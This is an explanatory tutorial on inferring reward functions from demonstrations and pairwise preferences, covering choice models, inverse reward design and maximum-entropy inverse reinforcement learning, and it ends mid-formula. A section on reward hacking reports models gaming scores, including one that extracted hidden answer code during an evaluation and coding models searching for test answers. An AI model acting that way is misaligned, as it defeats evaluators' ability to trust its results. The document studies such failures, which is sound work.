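# Learning a reward function from both demonstrations and preferences

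## What a reward, a demonstration and a preference are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to get the most reward. The reward is a number that a rule, called the reward function, gives to each situation or action. A person usually writes this rule as a formula or code. For many tasks nobody knows how to write a good one, so since around 2000 researchers have worked on ways to infer the reward function from what people do and what they say they like.

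Most of that work relies on demonstrations or pairwise preferences. A demonstration is an example of the task done properly. A pairwise preference is a judgement that one of two attempts is better than the other. Inferring a reward from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and fitting one to preferences is a form of preference-based reinforcement learning. Demonstrations and preferences are both evidence of what the person wants, so it is natural to try to fit one reward function to both.

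### The reinforcement learning loop

The thing that learns and acts is the agent, and everything outside it is its environment. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, describes their interaction as a loop over discrete time steps. At step $t$ the agent receives some representation of the current situation, the state $S_t$, and picks an action $A_t$. One step later it gets a number, the reward $R_{t+1}$, and finds itself in a new state $S_{t+1}$. Then it picks again. Written out, a run looks like this:

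$$S_0, A_0, R_1, S_1, A_1, R_2, S_2, \dots$$

This sequence is a trajectory. In reward learning the $R$s are unknown, so a trajectory normally includes only the states and actions. A short stretch of a trajectory is called a segment or clip.

The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. It can be a lookup table or a large neural network, and it may give probabilities instead of a single action. Training changes the policy so as to raise the return, which in the simplest case is the sum of all the rewards from now until the task ends. (Many algorithms also discount, that is, count later rewards for less than earlier ones.)

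The return matters more than the next reward because actions have delayed effects. One of the textbook's examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and -3 whenever its battery goes flat and somebody has to rescue it. Searching is the best way to find cans, but it runs down the battery, so a robot that considered only the next reward would search too often. A good policy sometimes recharges instead of collecting cans, even though recharging earns no reward.

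The reward function, which scores behaviour, is easily confused with the policy, which produces it. The textbook chapter treats the reward as external to the agent, even when the agent knows exactly how the environment computes it, because the reward defines the task. Systems that learn their reward function also keep it separate from the policy. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained two neural networks side by side, one to choose actions and one to estimate how much reward a person would assign to them.

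### A reward with unknown numbers in it

To learn a reward function from data, one must choose which kinds of function to consider. The usual choice is a parametric reward, which has a fixed form and some adjustable numbers, called parameters, to be estimated from the data.

The simpler of the two common forms is a weighted sum. Someone lists a few measurable features of behaviour, and the reward is each feature times its weight, all added up. In the notation of Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*,

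$$r(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top \theta,$$

where $\phi(s,a)$ is the list of features for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\theta$ is the list of weights. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, illustrate their theory with a small grid world in which a robot has to get past a rug. Their reward has three weights: one for keeping off the rug, one for not getting it dirty and one for reaching the goal.

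A delivery robot makes an even smaller example, small enough to do every calculation by hand. It can take any of three routes to its destination. Route A takes 4 minutes and never passes anything breakable. Route B takes 2 minutes and runs beside fragile objects for 1 metre. Route C takes 1 minute and runs beside them for 3 metres. The person who owns the robot wants fast deliveries and dislikes having it near the fragile objects, so the reward for a route is

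$$r = -\,\text{minutes} - w \times \text{metres}.$$

Here a whole route counts as one trajectory, and $r$ is its return. The two features are minutes and metres beside the fragile objects, and the only unknown weight is $w$. Each minute lowers $r$ by exactly 1, so $w$ is the number of extra minutes the owner would accept to avoid one metre beside the objects. For example, an owner with $w = 3$ would accept up to three extra minutes to avoid each metre, and $w = 0$ means the owner doesn't care about the objects.

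The robot does not know $w$. It knows only that $w$ is 0, 1 or 3, and before any evidence comes in it gives each value a probability of 1/3. (Such a starting probability is a prior.) These are the rewards:

| Route | Minutes | Metres beside fragile objects | Reward if $w=0$ | Reward if $w=1$ | Reward if $w=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | −2 | −3 | −5 |
| C | 1 | 3 | −1 | −4 | −10 |

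Route C is best for an owner whose $w$ is 0, B for one whose $w$ is 1, and A for one whose $w$ is 3, so a robot that gets $w$ wrong takes the wrong route. One such mistake loses a lot of reward. If the robot assumes $w = 0$ when the truth is 3, it takes C and gets −10 instead of the −4 it would have got from A.

The other common form is a neural network that takes a situation and an action and outputs a number. Its parameters are the strengths of its internal connections. There may be very many of them, but nobody has to list features beforehand. Christiano and colleagues used such a network for Atari video games, computing the reward from the four most recent observations of the game. In language models, the situation is a prompt, the action is the model's answer, and the network, called a reward model, scores the pair. The drawback of this flexibility is that nobody can tell from the parameters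 what the network rewards, whereas one can see from $w$ how much each metre lowers the reward.

### Demonstrations, and the difference between copying and inferring

A demonstration is a trajectory that a person or an expert produces to show how to do the task. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, define it as a sample from an expert policy, and generally assume that it is optimal by the demonstrator's own internal reward. That optimality assumption is a strong one to make about people, but it was safer in their experiments, where the demonstrators were trained agents selected for high scores. Unlike a correction, a demonstration doesn't respond to anything the agent has done.

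For the delivery robot, a demonstration might be the owner steering it along route B. For a language model, a demonstration is a prompt together with an expert's answer. Zeng and colleagues, for example, pair a question about the capital of the United States with "Washington, DC".

One can use such data without thinking about rewards at all. Behavioural cloning treats the demonstrations as a supervised learning problem: the states are the inputs, the demonstrated actions are the correct labels, and training adjusts the policy $\pi$ to make those labels as probable as possible. In symbols, it minimises the average of

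$$-\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

over the demonstrated pairs of state and action. The standard first step in adapting a language model to follow instructions, supervised fine-tuning, minimises the same quantity, with prompts for states and expert answers for actions.

Behavioural cloning produces a policy, while inverse reinforcement learning produces a reward function, which one must then use to train a policy. The extra step can help when circumstances change. Suppose the owner steers the robot along B, and someone later blocks B. A policy cloned from that drive has learned which way to turn at each corner of B, but it has no ranking of A and C. A reward function with a value for $w$ scores both: C is better if $w$ is 0, A is better if $w$ is 3, and they tie if $w$ is 1. A single drive along B may not be enough to determine $w$, but $w$ is the right kind of quantity to infer.

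*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) groups behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning under learning from demonstrations, since both need somebody who can supply examples of the desired behaviour. Learning from preferences doesn't require anyone to supply such examples.

### Preferences, and the difference between comparing and rating

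A pairwise preference is a person's judgment of which of two trajectories, or two answers from a language model, is better. The person doesn't have to be able to do the task. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors with a one- or two-sentence description of the task watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and took 3 to 5 seconds to judge a typical pair. They could pick either clip, call the two equally good, or say they couldn't compare them. The researchers recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded the incomparable pairs.

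A rating is a different kind of feedback from a comparison. A rating gives one trajectory a number, such as 7 out of 10 for route B, while a comparison records only which of two trajectories is better, such as B over C. Metz and colleagues, who used both, fitted ratings by squared error, which pushes the total reward of a clip towards the rater's number, so the reward takes on the rater's scale. For comparisons, they adjusted the reward function until it predicted the recorded choices well, which constrains only the rewards of the two clips in a pair relative to each other.

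This would make ratings more informative if people used the scale consistently, but there is some reason to doubt that they do. Jeon and colleagues point to empirical studies in which people rewarded or punished an agent according to how well it did relative to their expectations. A 7 from a rater who expected little may be given for worse behaviour than a 5 from one who expected a lot. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over absolute scores because they found comparisons easier for people to give in some domains and just as useful for learning what people prefer.

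Researchers use the terms in this area inconsistently. Kaufmann and colleagues use "preference-based reinforcement learning" for learning from relative judgements: comparisons and rankings of trajectories, and preferences between states or between actions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began as another name for the same thing but now also covers ratings, corrections, advice and many other kinds of feedback. Some authors also reserve "preference-based" for methods that learn a policy directly from preferences, without fitting a reward. Only methods that fit a reward are relevant to combining preferences with demonstrations in one reward function.

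### From rewards to choices

A single answer of "B over C" doesn't show how much better B is, but many answers can if people make mistakes more often when the options are close in reward. Estimating the difference from these answers requires a model of how a person's choices, including mistakes, depend on the reward.

The standard one is the Boltzmann choice model. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the choice set, the options from which the person picks, and let $r(c)$ be the reward of option $c$. The probability that the person picks $c$ is

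$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}.$$

Each option gets a weight that grows exponentially with its reward, and dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives the probability that the person picks that option. The rationality coefficient $\beta$ sets how fast the weights grow with reward. At $\beta = 0$ all the weights equal 1 and the person picks at random. As $\beta$ grows, the probability of picking the best option rises, and in the limit the person always picks it. Metz and colleagues assumed that limit, $\beta = \infty$, in their baseline experiments.

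Now let there be only two options, 1 and 2. The formula becomes

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\exp(\beta r_1)}{\exp(\beta r_1) + \exp(\beta r_2)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta (r_1 - r_2))},$$

where $1 \succ 2$ means that the person prefers 1. The second step just divides top and bottom by $\exp(\beta r_1)$. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since the 1950s to turn the results of pairwise contests into scores. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two players gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

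With $\beta = 1$, a person choosing between two options whose rewards differ by 1 picks the better one about 73% of the time. If the rewards differ by 2, that rises to 88%. With $\beta = 3$ and a difference of 1, it is 95%.

Zeng and colleagues derive the exponential form by assuming that the person perceives each option's reward with some random error added and then picks whichever looks best. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, the choice probabilities are exactly the formula above with $\beta = 1$. Jeon and colleagues instead consider a person who settles for an option that is, on average, within some margin of the best. The most random pattern of choice that fits this description is also the Boltzmann model, and a wider margin means a lower $\beta$. Both derivations show what one has to assume for the formula to be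 right, but not that people really choose this way.

The probabilities in the formula depend only on differences in reward, so adding 10 to every option's reward changes none of them. The formula also always multiplies the reward by $\beta$, so doubling all the rewards and halving $\beta$ changes nothing either. A value for $\beta$ therefore means little until someone fixes the units of the reward. The delivery robot's reward has fixed units, since each minute lowers it by 1. Christiano and colleagues left $\beta$ out of their version, which amounts to setting it to 1 and letting the network learn the scale of the reward.

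*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) studies what value $\beta$ should have. In the language-model literature, $\beta$ often stands for something else. In Zeng and colleagues' tutorial, it is the weight of a penalty that keeps the trained model close to a reference model. The reward is multiplied by the rationality coefficient but divided by this penalty weight, so a large penalty weight makes behaviour less sensitive to reward.

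## The case against writing the reward by hand

Estimating a reward function from people's choices takes a lot of trouble, and it would be pointless if somebody could just write the right one down. The argument that people can't, or can't reliably, goes roughly like this:

1. For many tasks, nobody can write down everything that matters.
2. A strong optimiser exploits whatever the written reward leaves out.
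3. People can often show or recognise good behaviour that they cannot define.
4. So the reward should be inferred from what people show and judge.

The first three are empirical claims, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### Writing down everything that matters

Driving is one task where it is hard to write the reward by hand. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, list what a reward for a self-driving car would have to cover: progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. The designer has to put a number on each item and then combine the numbers into one. The researchers tried to do this for three of the items and had difficulty with all three. Progress, for example, might be the fraction of the route completed. A company whose cars always stop exactly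 halfway would then score the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, though Knox and colleagues would much rather ride with the second. Obeying the law is no easier to score, because the penalties for breaking it include fines, lost time and sometimes prison, and there is no obvious way to measure these on a single scale.

They also examined the rewards in 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for driving. For nine of these rewards, they calculated the scores of two imaginary drives, one in which the car crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score.

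A harder test is how often a car could crash before the reward ranked it below a parked one. Suppose a 10-kilometre trip earns 100 points, spread evenly over the distance, while staying parked earns 0 and a crash subtracts 60. Crashing halfway then scores 50 − 60 = −10, which is correctly worse than parking. But a car that completes one trip for every ten such crashes scores the same as the parked car, even though it crashes once every 6 kilometres on average. At 10 points per kilometre, the break-even distance in kilometres is a tenth of the penalty, so a designer who wanted at least 1,000 kilometres between crashes would need a penalty of 10,000.

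Knox and colleagues compared the break-even distances of the nine published rewards with the crash rates of American drivers. Even under the strictest reward, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old and still break even. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. But a large crash penalty can teach a car that still drives badly never to move, so Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

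In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied a much easier task, in which an agent in a small grid world should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward function is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 for every other step would have been enough.

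Booth and colleagues gave thirty people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, an hour to choose a reward function and a learning algorithm. Of the rewards they submitted, 53% failed to encode the task, meaning that for at least one placement of the food and water, the best policy under that reward was not a good policy for the task. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, 0.3 for being only hungry and −0.35 for being only thirsty. Each number looks sensible on its own, but because rewards add up over time, the best policy under them is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely, collecting 0.3 at every step. Booth and colleagues trace such mistakes to the habit of setting the numbers by asking how good each state is in itself, which 83% of the participants did. Only 30% mentioned how the rewards would accumulate.

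The participants also fitted their rewards to the algorithm they were using. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 people who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had tried but not submitted a reward that did far better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Designing rewards by trial and error is normal. In a separate survey of 24 experts, 92% had designed their latest reward that way.

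Neither study quite proves that nobody can write down everything that matters. The grid-world goal was easy to write down, so that experiment shows that trained people specify even simple goals badly. The driving study is more relevant, but it covers the rewards researchers have written, which may not be the best anyone could write. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that work on autonomous driving pays too little attention to reward design, which suggests that more effort would help.

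Better tools would also help. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) presents a tool that searches for situations in which the current driving reward leads to bad behaviour, so that the designer can revise it. In tests with simulated designers, it led to better rewards than picking situations at random or by how difficult they looked. One useful situation was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the self-driving car crashed. Other researchers have language models draft the reward, and *ROOT* (2026) cites several such systems.

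I would be wrong, though, to count all this as writing without human judgement.

Someone still has to recognise the car's behaviour as bad. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric that compares a reward's ranking of behaviour with a person's ranking, and warns that the result is unreliable if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe. Better tools may make hand-written rewards workable, but they rely on the same human judgements as learned rewards.

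### What an optimiser does with the gaps

Gaps in a hand-written reward can do more harm when the agent is better at maximising it. Suppose the delivery robot's owner has a true reward with $w = 3$ but writes one that counts only minutes. Route C then scores highest on the written reward and lowest on the true one, and route A does the opposite. A robot that can find only route A does well by the owner's standards. One that also finds B does a little worse, and one that finds C does much worse.

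The best-known real case is an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game (*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, 2016). The researchers used the game's score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the goal of finishing the race. But players score by hitting targets along the route, and the agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, catching fire and crashing into other boats, and scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the course. DeepMind (2020) classes this as a failure of reward shaping, which means adding rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn. Here the rewards for hitting targets changed which policy was best.

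*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls a written reward unhackable if no change of policy can raise it while lowering the true reward. It proves that when the agent may use any policy, including those that choose actions at random, a written reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. So nearly every imperfect reward can be hacked. The theorem doesn't show that training will find a policy that does so, and when the agent has only a limited set of policies to choose from, useful unhackable rewards exist.

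Recent language models find loopholes in scoring rules. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code detailing the expected answer. When METR (2026) tried to measure this model's time horizon in June, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these estimates robust. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup, though it thinks the prompts and the wording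 of the tasks can affect the rate. The score was a test result, not a training reward, so this case doesn't show how the model came to cheat.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, suggests that coding models learn to search for answers during training. They are typically rewarded for passing a hidden set of tests, so if the answer is available in the training environment, finding it earns the same reward as working it out. Gui removed the answers from a test environment, and nearly every model still searched for them, mostly on the hardest problems. But the experiment used only 20 problems, chosen because they were hard enough to provoke this behavior, and it did not test the theory about training.

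Not every capable model behaves like this. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the rate of exploits ranged from 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero to 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which still completed more than 86% of the tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, notes that DeepSeek-V3, a sibling of R1-Zero without its reinforcement learning, had a rate of only 0.6%. It calls that comparison suggestive and warns against inferring a general effect of scale from such rates. Strong optimisers therefore don't always exploit what a reward leaves out, but they do so often enough that a designer has to plan for it.

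Designers can patch a reward only when they notice bad behaviour, and subtle loopholes are harder to notice than blatant ones. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because trial and error had already removed them. But in one of the papers, the cars took worse lines around a racetrack, partly because the reward was higher near the centre. A patch may also work only with the algorithm and in the situations the designer tested.

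### Showing, judging and defining

OpenAI's post on the boat race suggests two remedies that don't require a better formula. Most people who play the game try to finish the course, so an agent that learned from them would too. A very small amount of human feedback might also have been enough to stop the boat from going in circles.

Demonstrating takes more skill than judging. A demonstrator has to know, at each moment, which action will lead to a good result later. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that a person who only judges outcomes can leave the agent to work out which actions were responsible for them, which is called the credit assignment problem. Someone who could never steer the boat through the course can still see that it isn't getting anywhere. For the same reason, learning from demonstrations doesn't usually produce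 an agent much better than the demonstrator, while learning from judgements might.

Leike and colleagues assume that, for many tasks, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the right behaviour. But they point out that judging whether "yes" is the right answer to a question can take as much knowledge as answering it. They think asking for an explanation makes evaluation easier again, since explanations are typically easier to check than to produce. For tasks still too complex for a person to judge directly, they propose that agents trained on simpler tasks help with the evaluation, though they don't claim this is guaranteed to work.

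Rare events are a more ordinary problem. A person can easily compare a crash with a parked car, because they can see the crash. But if one car crashes every 1,000 kilometres and another every 100,000, a person who watches a short drive by each will almost always see two safe drives and have no way to tell which car is better.

People also make some of the same mistakes when judging behaviour as they do when writing rewards. Booth and colleagues cite earlier work in which non-experts who trained an agent by giving it feedback were as short-sighted as the experts who chose the four numbers, and largely ignored how rewards add up.

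### Replacing the written reward, or treating it as evidence

Even a flawed written reward contains information about what its author wanted, and throwing it away to learn a new one from demonstrations and preferences would lose that information. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) keeps the written reward and treats it as evidence about the true reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, and the terrain she has in mind contains none. A robot that takes her reward literally may drive straight through lava. They assume instead that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. On a map without lava, a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same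 behaviour, so Alice's reward is not evidence that she is indifferent to lava.

In symbols, let $\tilde w$ be the weights the designer wrote, $w^*$ the true weights and $\tilde M$ the environment she had in mind. The model is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\right]\right),$$

where $\xi$ is a trajectory the robot would follow in $\tilde M$ if it were pursuing $\tilde w$. The expectation is the true reward that the written weights would earn there. This is the Boltzmann choice model again, with a choice set made up of the reward functions she could have written. Bayes' rule then turns the written reward into a probability distribution over true ones.

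Suppose the delivery robot's owner had in mind a building with no fragile objects and wrote a reward that counts only minutes. Any value of $w$ would have produced the same behaviour in that building, so the formula gives no information about $w$, and 0, 1 and 3 keep their probabilities of 1/3 each. The robot then has to choose between routes A, B and C. If it takes the formula literally, it picks C. If it maximises the average reward over the three values of $w$, it picks B, which averages −3.3 against −4 for A and −5 for C. If it guards against the worst case, it picks A, which never scores below −4, while B could score −5 and C −10.

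Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a worst-case rule, because maximising the average ignores how uncertain the robot is. In their simulated grid worlds, robots that reasoned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when the designer had built no lava detector. The method did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had learned only the familiar kinds of terrain.

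If the owner doesn't mind the fragile objects, taking route A out of caution wastes three minutes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that avoids lava but would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, and they expect that the robot will need to ask the designer further questions. Their model also treats the designer's errors as random, while participants in the grid-world study tended to make the same kind of mistake. The study does support the basic idea that a reward can be good evidence about some situations and poor evidence about others. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the submitted rewards worked, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners.

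Later work loosens the requirements on the designer. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets people write a separate reward for each environment and combines those rewards into a distribution over the true reward. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the true reward need not be one the designer could have written. A written reward can thus serve as evidence alongside demonstrations and preferences. One of the approximations in the original paper converts the written reward into demonstrations. The robot computes how it would behave under that reward in the original environment, then runs inverse reinforcement learning as if it had seen $\beta$ demonstrations of that behaviour.

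### Whether the learned reward is right

People have information about what they want that their formulas leave out, which is a reason to learn rewards. This argument doesn't prove that a learned reward will be right. That conclusion also requires the assumption, which Leike and colleagues state separately, that a system can learn the user's intentions accurately enough.

A reward learned as a weighted sum of features still omits any feature that nobody listed. A neural network can avoid that problem, but OpenAI warned in a 2016 post that the reward a network extrapolates might be high in regions that match no reasonable goal. The theorem about unhackable rewards applies to any imperfect reward, learned or handwritten, and agents exploit learned rewards too.

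Knox and colleagues see no way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the true one, and they consider it unacceptable to trust one blindly when safety is at stake. They offer a partial check, which is to run the same tests on a learned reward as on a hand-written one. For example, anyone can compute whether it scores a crash above a parked car. These tests catch errors only where people already agree on the right answer.

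## What each kind of evidence says on its own

Fitting one reward function to both demonstrations and preferences requires a score for how well a candidate reward accounts for each. For preferences, the Bradley–Terry model provides this score by giving the probability of each answer under that reward. Researchers took most of a decade to find a good score for demonstrations, and their earlier attempts show why a demonstration is harder to interpret than it looks.

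### Too many rewards fit

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) starts with the simplest case, in which the observed behaviour is optimal. Even then, many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because it makes all behaviours equally good.

The delivery robot's reward avoids that trivial answer because each minute subtracts a fixed 1. But suppose the owner drives route B, and that B is the best route for this owner. Then B's reward of $-2-w$ must be at least A's reward of $-4$ and at least C's reward of $-1-3w$. Any $w$ from 0.5 to 2 satisfies both conditions.

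Ng and Russell's remedy is a heuristic that chooses the reward separating the observed behaviour from the alternatives as widely as possible. This makes the search a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. For the robot, B beats A by $2-w$ and C by $2w-1$. The smaller of these leads is largest at $w=1$, where B beats both by 1. But the drive along B supports $w=1$ no more than it supports 0.6 or 1.9. Assuming optimal behaviour also rules out mistakes. If the owner drives A on Monday and C on Tuesday, no value of $w$ makes both drives optimal, because A is best only if $w$ is at least 2 and C only if it is at most 0.5.

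### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stopped trying to identify the reward and looked only for a policy as good as the expert's. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The value of a policy $\pi$ then depends on its behaviour only through its feature expectations $\mu(\pi)$, which are the average totals of each feature, with later steps discounted. If the robot averages as many minutes and metres per trip as its owner, it earns the same average reward, whatever $w$ is. In general, for any list of weights $\theta$ whose length as a vector is at most 1,

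$$|\theta^\top \mu(\pi) - \theta^\top \mu_E| \le \lVert \mu(\pi) - \mu_E \rVert,$$

where $\mu_E$ stands for the expert's feature expectations. Their algorithm shrinks the right-hand side in rounds:

1. Start with any policy and work out its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Train a policy that is optimal for those weights and add it to the collection.
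4. Stop when the margin is small enough. Otherwise go back to step 2.

At the end, the algorithm can mix the policies it has collected, picking one at random for each trip, so that the averages are close to the expert's. Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop ends after a limited number of rounds, and that the number of demonstrations that suffices for a given accuracy grows only a little faster than the number of features.

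Adding preferences later requires the reward weights, which Abbeel and Ng's algorithm produces as a by-product. They acknowledge that the algorithm may never recover the expert's reward. Their inequality also implies that a policy that matches the expert's features can't do much worse or much better than the expert.

Matching can be ambiguous too. Suppose the robot counted only metres. An owner who always takes B averages 1 metre per trip. A robot that takes A on two trips out of three and C on the other also averages 1 metre, so it matches the owner without ever taking B. Counting minutes as well excludes this mixture, which averages 3 minutes per trip, while B takes 2. But Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when the demonstrations are imperfect, many different mixtures generally match all the features.

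### The maximum-entropy model

Ziebart and colleagues choose among the mixtures by the principle of maximum entropy. Of all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrated features, they take the most spread-out one, which favours no trajectory more than the matching requires. In an environment without randomness, it has the form

$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta^\top f_\tau)}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau'} \exp(\theta^\top f_{\tau'}),$$

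where $f_\tau$ is the list of feature totals along trajectory $\tau$. The sum $Z$, known as the partition function, runs over all possible trajectories. This is the Boltzmann choice model with $\beta = 1$ and every trajectory in the choice set. A demonstration no longer has to be optimal. It only has to be more probable than worse trajectories.

Fitting the reward is now ordinary statistics: find the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. If $\tilde f$ is the average of the demonstrations' feature totals, their average log-likelihood is

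$$L(\theta) = \theta^\top \tilde f - \log Z(\theta).$$

Differentiating $\log Z$ gives the feature totals of every trajectory, weighted by its probability. So the gradient, the direction in which to move the weights, is

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid \theta)\, f_\tau.$$

The gradient is the expert's feature counts minus the expected counts under the model. Each update raises a feature's weight if the expert's count is above the expected count and lowers it if the count is below. The fit is finished when the two counts match for every feature. If the environment has no randomness, gradient ascent can't get stuck at a local maximum below the global one.

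For the delivery robot, fitting starts at $w=1$, where the model gives A, B and C probabilities of 21%, 58% and 21%. The expected distance beside the fragile objects is therefore $0.58 + 3 \times 0.21 = 1.21$ metres. If the owner drove B once, that drive had only 1 metre. Since metres lower the reward, fitting raises $w$ until the expected distance is also 1 metre, at about $w=1.23$. At that value, the model still gives B a probability of only 59%.

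Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS records covered more than 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 features, including the miles on each type of road and the number of turns of each kind. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their starting points and destinations. On average, the model's most probable route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one. The figure was 72.4% for the fastest route by expected travel time and 77.7% for the best rival method.

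That last gap is small, but the advantage in probabilities was larger. The average log probability of a real route was −6.85 under the maximum-entropy model and −7.91 under the only competing model that produced probabilities, so a typical route is nearly three times as probable under the maximum-entropy model. For combining evidence, accurate probabilities matter more than correctly guessing the most likely route.

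The alternative, a turn-by-turn model, assumes that drivers make a new choice at each junction, and that the probability of each turn rises exponentially with the best reward still obtainable after it. If three routes are equally good and two of them share their first street, this model splits 50–50 at the first junction, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third. In the turn-by-turn model, the best route may not be the most probable.

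### The sum over all trajectories

The delivery robot has three routes, so its $Z$ has three terms. A robot that chooses among three directions at each of 20 crossings has $3^{20}$ routes, or about 3.5 billion, and each additional crossing triples the number. Fitting the weights requires recomputing the sum after each adjustment, because new weights change every term.

Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing the trajectories by working backwards from the end. At each state, they take every available action, multiply the exponential of the state's reward by the sum already computed for the next state, and add up the results. Trajectories that meet at a state share the rest of the calculation, so the work grows with the number of states and steps instead of the number of trajectories. The probability of taking an action is its share of the total at that state. A forward pass from the starting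 state then gives the expected number of visits to each state, and multiplying these by the features gives the expected counts in the gradient. The method worked on a network of over 300,000 road segments, though they considered only a fixed class of reasonably good routes to save time.

This calculation needs a finite list of states and a map of where each action leads. If actions have random outcomes, the 2008 method is only an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, handles random environments correctly by letting each action depend only on what has happened so far. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it the most popular formulation of IRL.

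The joints of a robot arm move continuously, so there is no list of states to work through. One way out is to estimate $Z$ from a sample. In guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016, a policy trained alongside the reward supplies $N$ trajectories $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_N$, and the estimate is

$$Z \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\exp(r(\tau_i))}{q(\tau_i)},$$

where $q(\tau_i)$ is the probability that the policy produces $\tau_i$. Dividing by $q$ corrects for the policy producing some trajectories more often than others. The estimate is poor if high-reward trajectories rarely turn up in the sample, so the method keeps training the policy on the latest version of the reward.

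Adversarial methods avoid computing $Z$ directly. They train a second network, the discriminator, to tell the expert's behaviour from the policy's, while the policy trains to make this harder. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon published in 2016, the discriminator can take any form. If training succeeds completely, it gives everything a 50% chance of coming from the expert, and a constant is no use as a reward. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, accordingly class GAIL as imitation without a learned reward. They class adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), from 2017, as IRL proper. AIRL gives the discriminator a fixed structure,

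$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp(f(s,a))}{\exp(f(s,a)) + \pi(a \mid s)},$$

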